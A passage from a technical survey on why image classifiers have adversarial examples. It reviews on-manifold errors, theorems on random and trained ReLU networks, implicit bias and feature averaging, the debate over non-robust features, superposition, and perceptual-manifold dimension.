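Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the high dimension of these regions is the fundamental cause of adversarial examples, but their method makes this hard to establish. Each search starts from static, which varies equally in all directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a slight change, so the samples keep nearly all of the static's variation, while a robust network requires a larger change. The ratio may therefore be largely another measure of fragility. The experiment does show that ordinary networks confidently label static, which is very far from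 any photograph.

### Errors on the manifold

Off-manifold directions cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because networks also make errors on the manifold. On the concentric spheres, only one direction leads off the data, and Gilmer and colleagues still found errors by moving along the sphere. Stutz, Hein and Schiele reported in 2019 that image classifiers also have on-manifold adversarial examples, after searching manifolds learned by generative models and a synthetic dataset with a known manifold. According to Kindermans and Staats's summary of the synthetic experiment in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), most ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, and networks that generalised better were also more robust on the manifold. This suggests that on-manifold adversarial examples are much the same as ordinary test errors.

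Kindermans and Staats ran a larger test with a manifold they controlled completely. Their Squiggles dataset consists of 60-by-60-pixel drawings of a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns a list of random numbers into a curve and then a picture, so every list gives a genuine drawing, and a program can compute its true label. An attacker who changes the numbers stays on the manifold, while one who changes the pixels almost always leaves it.

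They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million drawings, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered drawings | 98.75% |
| Most effective on-manifold attack | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack with an l2 length of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| The same pixel attack after training with noise | 92.84% |

Restricting the attacks to the manifold cut the error rate from 87% to 5%. The on-manifold attacks on photographs failed merely because they were too short, but short length alone does not explain the failures here. Kindermans and Staats tried nine attack sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest, and recomputed the true label each time. Larger changes more often altered the true label and sometimes made the drawing easier to classify. The search may still have missed some errors, since following a gradient over long distances is unreliable.

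The on-manifold errors were few, and many were on drawings in which a person would have trouble seeing whether the curve crossed itself. In those drawings, a small change to the underlying numbers would have changed the true label. The pixel attack, in contrast, worked on easy drawings as well as hard ones.

In the last row of the table, Kindermans and Staats added noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the training pixels. They describe this as inflating the manifold, so that the training data includes pictures slightly off it. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times that of the attack. The remaining errors were again mostly on difficult drawings, though most of the attack's effect still came from its off-manifold part. The benefit was smaller for larger pictures, with an accuracy of 88.5% on drawings of 120 by 120 pixels under an attack of the same strength per pixel. Ford and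 colleagues also found noise training much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have far fewer pictures and less certain labels.

For Squiggles, off-manifold directions account for more than nine tenths of the errors under attack. No comparable figure exists for photographs, because nobody knows exactly where their manifold lies. The manifold's low dimension explains why most small adversarial changes lead off it and why a test set fails to reveal the errors there, but not why the score gap falls so steeply in those directions. Leftover starting weights have been proven to cause this steepness only in a simple case. Measurements on photographs do not settle whether deep networks respond more strongly to changes in off-manifold directions or about equally in all directions. Some of the steepness may be useful, since a direction in which photographs hardly vary can still carry a little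 information about the class.

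## Why does training settle on a nearby boundary?

A classifier with a distant boundary can exist but be hard to find by training. Gradient descent starts from random weights, which already place the boundary close to the inputs. In some simplified settings, researchers have proved that the boundary is still close when training ends, even though a much more distant one would fit the data equally well.

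### The boundary before training

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with random weights,

f(x) = u₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + uₘReLU(wₘ·x).

Suppose x has n values of typical size 1, so its length is about √n. With the standard starting weights, each wᵢ·x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Let each uᵢ be randomly 1/√m or −1/√m. About half of the units are active, so f(x) is typically about √½ ≈ 0.7 in size. The gradient's length is also about 0.7, as in the earlier example of leftover starting weights. The boundary is therefore about 1 away from x, which is less than 2% of the length of a standardised CIFAR-10 picture.

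A step of length 1 turns such a picture by about one degree, which switches roughly 0.6% of the units on or off, so the slope hardly changes along the step. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that a single step along the gradient almost always changes the answer. For ReLU units, the theorem requires somewhat more units than input values, but fewer than exponentially many.

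*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first theorem of this kind for ℓ² changes. It covers deep networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) allows a much wider range of widths, for any fixed depth. It also shows that the effect can disappear if the number of layers grows as a power of n, because a random network that deep can give almost the same output for every input, which leaves no boundary to cross. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width and replaces ReLU with almost any other function. Its proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas the earlier proofs needed this in every direction.

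These theorems hold for any fixed input, so they apply even to tasks that have a robust classifier. But a random network hasn't learned anything, and training could in principle push the boundary away. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test of this on MNIST. They rescaled every digit to a length of 28 and trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, they found a perturbation a few units long that changed the network's answer. That distance is somewhat larger than the estimate for random weights, but still small compared with the digit's length.

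### A large margin in the weights

A network usually has so many weights that countless settings of them classify the whole training set correctly. Gradient descent reaches some kinds of solution much more readily than others, even though the loss does not explicitly favour them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias.

For a linear classifier, the implicit bias of training moves the boundary away from the data. Once every training example is on the correct side, larger weights lower the loss further, so the weights keep growing. The examples with the lowest scores then dominate the loss, and training turns the weights in the direction that raises these scores most for a given weight length. The classifier therefore converges to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary has the greatest possible l2 distance from the nearest training example.

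Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) found a similar rule for ReLU networks. Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and constants, and let the labels be 1 and −1. If training reaches a low enough loss, θ gradually turns towards a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to label × score ≥ 1 for every training example.

The theorem applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It guarantees only convergence to a KKT point, which satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution.

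The margin in this problem compares the scores with the size of the weights. In a linear classifier, it is the same as the distance to the boundary. In a network, it can be very different, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show with a small example. They take n training inputs, where the i-th input has the value √n in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. Half of the inputs belong to each class. Two networks, each with one neuron per input, classify them all with scores of exactly 1 or −1:

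- The robust network gives neuron i the weights 2xᵢ/n and the constant −1. Each neuron is active only near its own input, so changing an answer takes a step of at least √n/2.
- The fragile network gives neuron i the weights xᵢ/n and no constant. At any training input, all the other neurons receive exactly zero, so the slightest push can activate them.

To fool the fragile network, an attacker moves an input slightly towards all n/2 inputs of the other class at once. Each opposing neuron contributes 4/n, so together they contribute 2, which turns a score of 1 into −1. The change has length 2√2 ≈ 2.8, however large n is. For n = 3,072, the robust network withstands any change shorter than 27.7.

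The fragile network nevertheless has the larger margin in the weights. For n = 3,072, its ‖θ‖² is 3,073, while the robust network's is 6,148. Most of the difference comes from the constants that keep the robust network's neurons inactive away from their own inputs. These constants don't improve the scores on the training data, so minimising ‖θ‖² pushes them towards zero.

### Theorems about trained networks

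Vardi and colleagues proved a more general result for m training inputs of length √n that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If each class makes up a fixed share of these inputs, then at every KKT point a single change with a length of order √(n/m) can flip the network's classification of every training input. The attacker adds the change for one class and subtracts it for the other. Yet a network that resists changes of order √n exists for the same data.

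This result holds for any number of neurons, but the proof allows only about n/3 training examples, even if the inputs are exactly perpendicular. In experiments with random points and random labels, Vardi and colleagues went well beyond this limit, using up to n^1.5 examples. One change much shorter than √n still flipped every example whose score was within 10% of the lowest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally easy to fool. Since the labels were random, these networks had only memorised their data, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a network generalises.

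Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theory to new inputs and larger training sets. Their data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have a length of √n and are nearly perpendicular, and the points scatter around them with normal noise. They proved three results for large n:

- After training to a KKT point, a two-layer ReLU network of any width classifies new points correctly with high probability, provided the training set is large enough to include every cluster.
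- If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change with a length of order √(n/k) flips the trained network's answer on nearly all new points.
- A network exists that is just as accurate and withstands changes of up to √n/8.

The same bias that makes the network generalise also makes it vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. The perturbation that changes the network's output points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This direction doesn't depend on the particular input or network, so the theorem also gives a simple example of perturbations that work across inputs and transfer between networks.

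At a KKT point, every neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so training itself has produced the steep slope that causes these weaknesses. The random weights that training leaves untouched outside the data's subspace are a separate source of weakness.

### Adding up the clusters

A linear score that adds the centres with their labels shows where √(n/k) comes from. Let μ₁, …, μₖ be exactly perpendicular centres of length √n with labels y₁, …, yₖ, and let

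score = w·x, where w = (y₁μ₁ + … + yₖμₖ)/n.

At the centre μ₁, every term except the first is zero, and the score is y₁ × n/n = y₁. The classifier is therefore correct at every centre, with a score gap of 1. The k perpendicular centres add up to a vector of length √(kn), so w has a length of √(kn)/n = √(k/n). Dividing the gap by this slope gives

distance to the boundary = √(n/k).

For n = 3,072 and k = 100, the distance √(n/k) is 5.5. Two centres are √(2n) = 78 apart, so the midpoint between two centres of opposite classes is 39 from each, seven times as far. With one cluster in each class (k = 2), √(n/k) is also 39, and the linear boundary passes through the midpoint. As k grows, the boundary moves closer to the centres even though the clusters stay equally far apart.

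Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. If the points scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, this scatter typically changes the score by 0.18. An error requires a change of 1, which happens for fewer than one in 50 million points.

Moving from μ₁ towards a single opposing centre changes the score slowly, because the component of w in that direction is only about a seventh of w's length. The attacker changes the score faster by moving slightly away from every centre of the right class and slightly towards every centre of the wrong one. The 100 small effects add up, as small changes to many pixels do in a weighted sum.

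The robust network of Frei and colleagues avoids this by giving each cluster its own neuron, with weights 4μᵢ/n and a constant of −2. At μ₁, the input to the first neuron is 4 − 2 = 2 and the input to every other neuron is −2, so the others stay inactive under small changes. The score reaches zero only after a step of √n/2 = 27.7. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU network remains sensitive to all k directions, as the linear score is, although it could in principle work like the robust network.

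### Feature averaging

Their proof describes the limit of training but doesn't specify exactly what each neuron learns. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that every neuron ends up pointing at the average of one class's cluster centres. They calculated that, with k clusters, a network built this way withstands changes slightly shorter than 1/√k of a centre's length but fails at slightly longer ones. For 100 clusters, the threshold is a tenth of a centre's length, or 5.5, the same as for the linear score.

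Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture in a closely related setting, where each cluster centre is treated as a feature. Under ordinary gradient descent from small random weights, each neuron on the positive side comes to weight all the positive centres almost equally, and the negative side does the same with its own centres. In effect, the network has one neuron per class. It is almost perfectly accurate on unaltered points, but its robust accuracy is close to zero for changes of order √(n/k). The proof covers a finite number of training steps, so it does not depend on the network getting close to a KKT point.

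Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels can prevent averaging. Training the network to predict the cluster, not just the class, aligns each neuron with a single centre. Summing the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that is robust to changes of order √n. A network that mixes other centres into each neuron can also predict every cluster correctly and still be fragile, but with the detailed labels, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the robust solution.

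To test this on images, they sorted the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the group labels and another on the class labels, then used both to predict the group. The network trained on ten labels was more accurate under attack, and the same was true on MNIST for telling even digits from odd ones. But detailed labels are not enough, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are already trained on all ten labels and their robust accuracy is close to zero at the usual perturbation sizes. Each class may still contain many unlabelled clusters, such as different breeds or viewpoints, but nobody has shown that averaging over these explains the remaining fragility.

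### When training finds the distant boundary

Changing the neurons can reverse the bias. Min and Vidal (2024) replaced ReLU with a polynomial version whose output, for an input of length 1, is

ReLU(w·x) × cos(angle between w and x)^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. A higher p shrinks the output of neurons that point only roughly towards their inputs. Suppose a class has 50 clusters whose centres are perpendicular to each other. The cosine of the angle between their average direction and any one centre is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14. With p = 3, a neuron pointing in the average direction therefore keeps only 2% of its ReLU output at each centre, while a neuron pointing straight at one centre keeps all of its output there.

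Min and Vidal conjectured that training a network with polynomial ReLUs of degree p ≥ 3 makes each neuron align with a single cluster centre. The network would then withstand input changes of up to about 0.71 times a centre's length, the distance from a centre to the midpoint between clusters. If p is too high, nearly every output is close to zero and training stalls. In their experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with polynomial ReLUs were much more robust than those with ordinary ReLUs.

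Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, worked out the largest l2 change that any accurate classifier can withstand when the data form normally distributed clusters with perpendicular centres. They proved that gradient flow on a two-layer polynomial ReLU network finds a classifier that reaches this limit without training on adversarial examples. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, bring this closer to practice by looking for approximate clusters of this kind in the internal features of pretrained networks.

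Training on adversarial examples also changes the bias of gradient descent. When a linear classifier trains on worst-case l-infinity perturbations of its inputs, gradient descent turns its weights towards the direction with the largest margin under such perturbations. An earlier proof of this needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with √n. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) improves on the earlier estimate of how fast the weights approach that direction.

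Even when the bias is favourable, training can take a very long time to benefit from it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied perhaps the smallest possible case, with two training points at −1 and 1 on a line and a network of two ReLU neurons. The most robust boundary is at 0. Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, the boundary lies at

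(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ their constants. The numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, because the updates shrink as the network becomes more confident. To halve the boundary's distance from 0, training therefore has to square the number of steps. If the boundary is 0.1 off after a million steps, it will be about 0.05 off after a trillion.

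In this example, the delay matters little, since a boundary at 0.1 still has 90% of the best possible margin. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow process can occur in a part of them, but they have not proved this. Slow convergence also limits how far the negative theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues apply to real networks, because the theorems describe the limit of training, and training may stop long before reaching it.

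### From clusters to photographs

All the proofs about trained ReLU networks concern two layers and highly idealised data. At a realistic input dimension of n = 3,072, Frei and colleagues' conditions allow at most nine clusters, even with exactly perpendicular centres and noise of only 1/√n per coordinate. Li and colleagues require n to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, which suggests billions of dimensions for ten clusters. They still observed averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so it also occurs outside the conditions of their proof.

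The cluster model also puts the boundary too far from the data. With 100 clusters, the distance is 5.5 for standardised inputs, or about 1.4 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1 if their standard deviation is 0.25. In an ordinary network, Paiton and colleagues found a misclassified input within 0.1 of almost half of their CIFAR-10 images. Even with 3,072 clusters, the most that can be perpendicular in this space, the linear boundary would still be 0.25 away. The comparison is rough, because photographs do not form perpendicular clusters, but it suggests that simple averaging is not enough to explain how close real boundaries are. Li and colleagues suspect that deep networks combine features in more complicated ways, for example by merging many robust local details into a single feature that is easy to disturb.

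## What do the perturbations show about what a network has learned?

In the cluster model, features that are robust on their own become fragile because the network averages them. Photographs may also contain patterns that are fragile to begin with. These patterns help classify new photographs, but a tiny change can reverse them, so a network that relies on them has a boundary close to the data. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and tested it by training networks on adversarial perturbations.

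### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they use these definitions:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that f tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.
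- It is useful but non-robust if the average is positive without an attack and negative under one.

Suppose a feature measures position along a single direction, and the data have standard deviation s along that direction. Scaling the feature to a variance of 1 divides it by s, so an l2 change of size ε to the input can move the feature by up to ε/s. An attack of that size can therefore reduce the feature's usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε/s. Since ρ is at most 1, the feature is non-robust whenever s is less than ε.

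For example, one measurement might average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation 1 within each class. A second might average 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second predicts the class better, with a usefulness of 0.89 compared with 0.71. An attack of size 0.5 lowers the usefulness of the first to 0.35 and that of the second to −3.58.

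The most accurate classifier gives the measurements weights of 1 and 40. It misclassifies 1.3% of inputs, and its boundary is 0.125 from the class averages. A classifier that uses only the first measurement has a boundary 1 away from the averages but misclassifies 16%. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it tends to produce the nearer boundary. Ilyas and colleagues analysed normally distributed classes of this sort and proved that robust training acts as if the data had extra scatter in every direction, which reduces the weight on measurements like the second.

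Tanay and Griffin had also attributed adversarial examples to directions in which the data hardly vary, but they thought overfitting caused most of the harmful tilt in the decision boundary. Patterns learned by overfitting would not help to classify new pictures.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the perturbations contain information that is valid for new pictures:

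1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for every training picture. In one version the choice was random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so cats became deer and dogs became frogs.
3. They used PGD to change each picture by an l2 length of at most 0.5, so that the network would assign it to the target class.
4. They labelled the changed picture with the target class.
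5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with ordinary cats labelled "deer". In the fixed version, a network that learned only the visible content would call new cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

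| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because 118 of the dataset's 203 underlying classes are dogs. If the test set has the same proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

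In the fixed version, only the perturbation connects a training picture with the true appearance of its new class, so the perturbations towards "deer" must contain something that also occurs in real photographs of deer. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the same network against the shifted labels, where "deer" is the right answer for a cat. Its accuracy was only 16.2%, which means it had learned more from the imperceptible perturbations than from the visible content of the pictures.

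They repeated the fixed version with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it learned almost nothing about the target classes from these perturbations.

The result is hard to explain if perturbations work only through random weights left over from the start of training. Those weights are unrelated to the classes, so a new network could not learn to recognise deer from perturbations based on them.

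The same patterns may explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained separately on similar pictures would each learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version. The designs that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the ResNet-50.

### Removing the fragile patterns from the pictures

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a training set that contained only robust features. For each training picture, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They started from a different, randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the result the label of the picture whose activations it matched. Features that the robust network ignored came from the randomly chosen picture, so they no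 longer predicted the label.

They trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the ordinary way. As a control, they made a second set using the activations of an ordinary network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, l2 0.25 | Under attack, l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
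| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The control shows that the procedure does not by itself make networks robust, so whether ordinary training produced a fragile or a moderately robust network depended on the pictures. The training method therefore cannot fully explain how robust a network is. But the robustified pictures depend on a network that had already been adversarially trained, so the experiment transfers part of that network's robustness without showing how to obtain it.

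### Leaks, errors and bugs

The relabelling experiment relies on the assumption that a small perturbation cannot carry robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that in the random version it can. Random labels start out unrelated to the visible content, so even slightly shifting a robust feature towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on the perturbed pictures using only ten provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. (The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%; the 88% that Goh gives for comparison is the Restricted ImageNet figure.) In the fixed version the same test gave 6.81%, below chance, because the robust features there point to the original class. The fixed version is therefore better evidence, although its accuracy is lower.

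*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argued that the experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. A network trained on unmodified pictures whose labels were all wrong still classified new pictures with accuracy well above chance. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that such errors contain features too. If a moderately accurate network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green, a new network trained on that label can learn to associate green with frogs.

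Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Besides the network under attack, Nakkiran trained ten others of the same design on the same data. Each step of the attack reduced

loss of the attacked network on the target class + average loss of the ten others on the correct class.

The attack therefore looks for pictures that only one network gets wrong. The last two columns of the table show the results of repeating the fixed version of the relabelling experiment with these pictures.

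| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | New network's accuracy after relabelling | Same, against shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, l-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, l2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Almost every picture therefore has a neighbour, within the usual l-infinity budget, that a network misclassifies for reasons specific to that network. Features that networks share can't be the only reason the boundary is that close. Nakkiran did not measure how much farther away these errors are than ordinary ones, and the l2 budget here is five times the usual one. Even with ordinary PGD in the l-infinity norm, the new network learned more from the visible animals than from the perturbations, so how much it learns from each depends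 on the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which the data contain no fragile patterns. Each picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and a little noise, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier withstands l-infinity changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such pictures was still robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. To fit a wrong label, the network must change its scores steeply between nearly identical pictures.

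Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing flaws such as overfitting would not remove those. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, and that training on them does not help a network classify ordinary data, which supports the link between transfer and shared features. Later researchers questioned whether robust and non-robust features can be separated. Springer and colleagues argued in 2021 that the two may be entangled in the same network.

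### Why can a network learn from perturbations?

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the relabelling experiment for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the N training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. In the limit of training, the network's answer for an input z depends only on the sign of

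S(z) = λ₁y₁(x₁·z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N·z),

where every λ is positive. The best l2 attack therefore adds a multiple of

λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N,

or subtracts it to reach the other class. This perturbation is a faint composite of the whole training set, much like the sum of cluster centres in feature averaging. It looks like noise because so many pictures overlap in it.

A second network, trained on the perturbed and relabelled inputs, answers according to the sign of

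weighted average of y′ₙ(xₙ·z) + ε × S(z)/length of the composite,

where y′ₙ is the new label of input n. The first term comes from the visible content with its wrong labels, and the second reproduces the original classifier. If the new labels are random, most of the first term cancels. For a test input that slightly resembles many training inputs, the second term is larger by a factor of order √N at the largest perturbations the theory allows, or about ten for 100 inputs. If the test input closely resembles only one or a few training inputs, the wrong labels can win.

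Kumano and colleagues repeated the experiment with other kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, l2 perturbations gave 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. Changing only a few pixels still gave 54.9% and 16.8%, respectively. They then trained the new network on perturbed static instead of perturbed pictures. It scored 28% to 33% on MNIST and 26% to 30% on pictures of clothing, but only about 10%, the chance level, on CIFAR-10.

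One of their artificial tests limits what such results can prove, because it shows that perturbations can pass on whatever a network has learned, even accidental patterns it has memorised. They trained a network on random inputs with random labels, then trained a second network on static with perturbations from the first network added. With 10,000 static pictures of 10,000 values each, the second network reproduced 99% of the random labels. The results with photographs are better evidence of real class information because neither network had seen the test pictures.

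The theory also requires perturbations to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the training set size N grows, but the perturbation budgets used in practice do not shrink this way. The theory explains how a perturbation can contain class information, but not how much this contributes to real decision boundaries lying close to data.

### Features that share dimensions

A pattern may also be fragile because of how the network stores it. Interpretability researchers often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as "furry" or "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than n features by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

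If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i.

The second part is interference. If every overlap vᵢ·vⱼ is 0.1, an ordinary picture that activates three other features at strength 1 produces interference of 0.3. An attacker who activates 100 other features at a strength of only 0.05 each produces 0.5. Many small effects add up across features inside the network, as they do across pixels in a weighted sum.

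Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, could cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active, because these networks represent more features when fewer are active at a time. Networks with more superposition generally had larger reconstruction errors when the input was perturbed by 10% of its length, though this vulnerability dropped temporarily when features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

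Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. They expected reconstruction error to be higher where there was more superposition. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the error was lower for adversarially trained networks. PGD also increased the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. Both results fit the explanation, but an adversarially trained network might be easier to reconstruct because it keeps less detail about each image.

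In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition more directly. In their artificial task, each group of input values gives evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes k class scores. Because the correct class of any changed input is known, they could count only changes that caused a misclassification without altering the correct class.

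Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer dimensions than classes, but when the two numbers were equal, each class had its own perpendicular direction and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples in this task. The successful perturbations also had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the theoretical optimum. This is weaker evidence, because the optimum in a linear network is the gradient of the score gap, which PGD follows anyway.

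The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on features that occurred independently, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When a strong pattern governed which features occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

They then trained vision transformers on photographs with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the scores of the uninvolved classes would change. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer because it reduced the number of dimensions the network used.

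This kind of correlation describes an attack's side effects, not the distance to the boundary. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have far more last-layer dimensions than classes, yet their boundaries are still close to the data. Superposition in earlier layers may contribute, but neither team has measured how much. Feature averaging makes networks fragile even when all the features are perpendicular, so superposition is not necessary for fragility. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, and suggest that it may matter most in networks with little capacity.

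### Do networks accept too many inputs?

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. For "cat", this includes every picture that the network classifies as a cat with that confidence, whether or not a person would call it one.

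Their samples from this set are the altered pictures of static. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of these pictures was close to the full 3,072 dimensions, compared with about ten for real photographs of a class.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so each sample instead had to reach a similarity of at least 0.6 with its caption. Photographs that match a general caption typically reach about 0.3, and static about 0.25. Even at this threshold, the samples for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied as widely as those for gibberish, and all of them looked like noise.

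Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in nearly every direction must pass close to every photograph. They compared 18 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and cite the lower ratios of the more robust ones as support. They also object that non-robust features alone would not explain why the entire region becomes more compact in robust networks.

Two details support the simpler explanation that the ratio mainly reflects the static from which each search starts. The ordinary network's participation ratio of 3,060 is close to that of pure static. A million images of static, the same number as in the experiment, would have a ratio of about 3,063 rather than 3,072 because of random variation in a finite sample. The samples' frequency spectrum was also flat, like that of static, whereas real photographs vary much more at coarse scales than at fine ones.

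None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce its ratio, so the comparison cannot show that reducing it would make a network robust. A network can also be considerably robust without a low ratio. One had a robust accuracy of 43% even though the ratios for its ten classes were between 1,397 and 3,016. When the ratio fell, the remaining directions were barely closer than chance to those in which photographs vary.

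To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. They estimated the average squared distance from a random point to it as

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius and the second term counts only if √(d/6) is larger than R. The first term measures distance in the directions where the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a squared distance of 1/6 on average, so each such direction contributes 1/6. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and gives only about 11 in the second case, while the figure of 50 agrees with a direct calculation.)

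A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. In an ordinary network, Paiton and colleagues found a misclassified image within 0.25 of 98 out of 100 photographs, about 28 times closer. Salvatore and colleagues checked that real networks' regions are only slightly closer to photographs than to static, so starting from photographs rather than static does not explain the difference.

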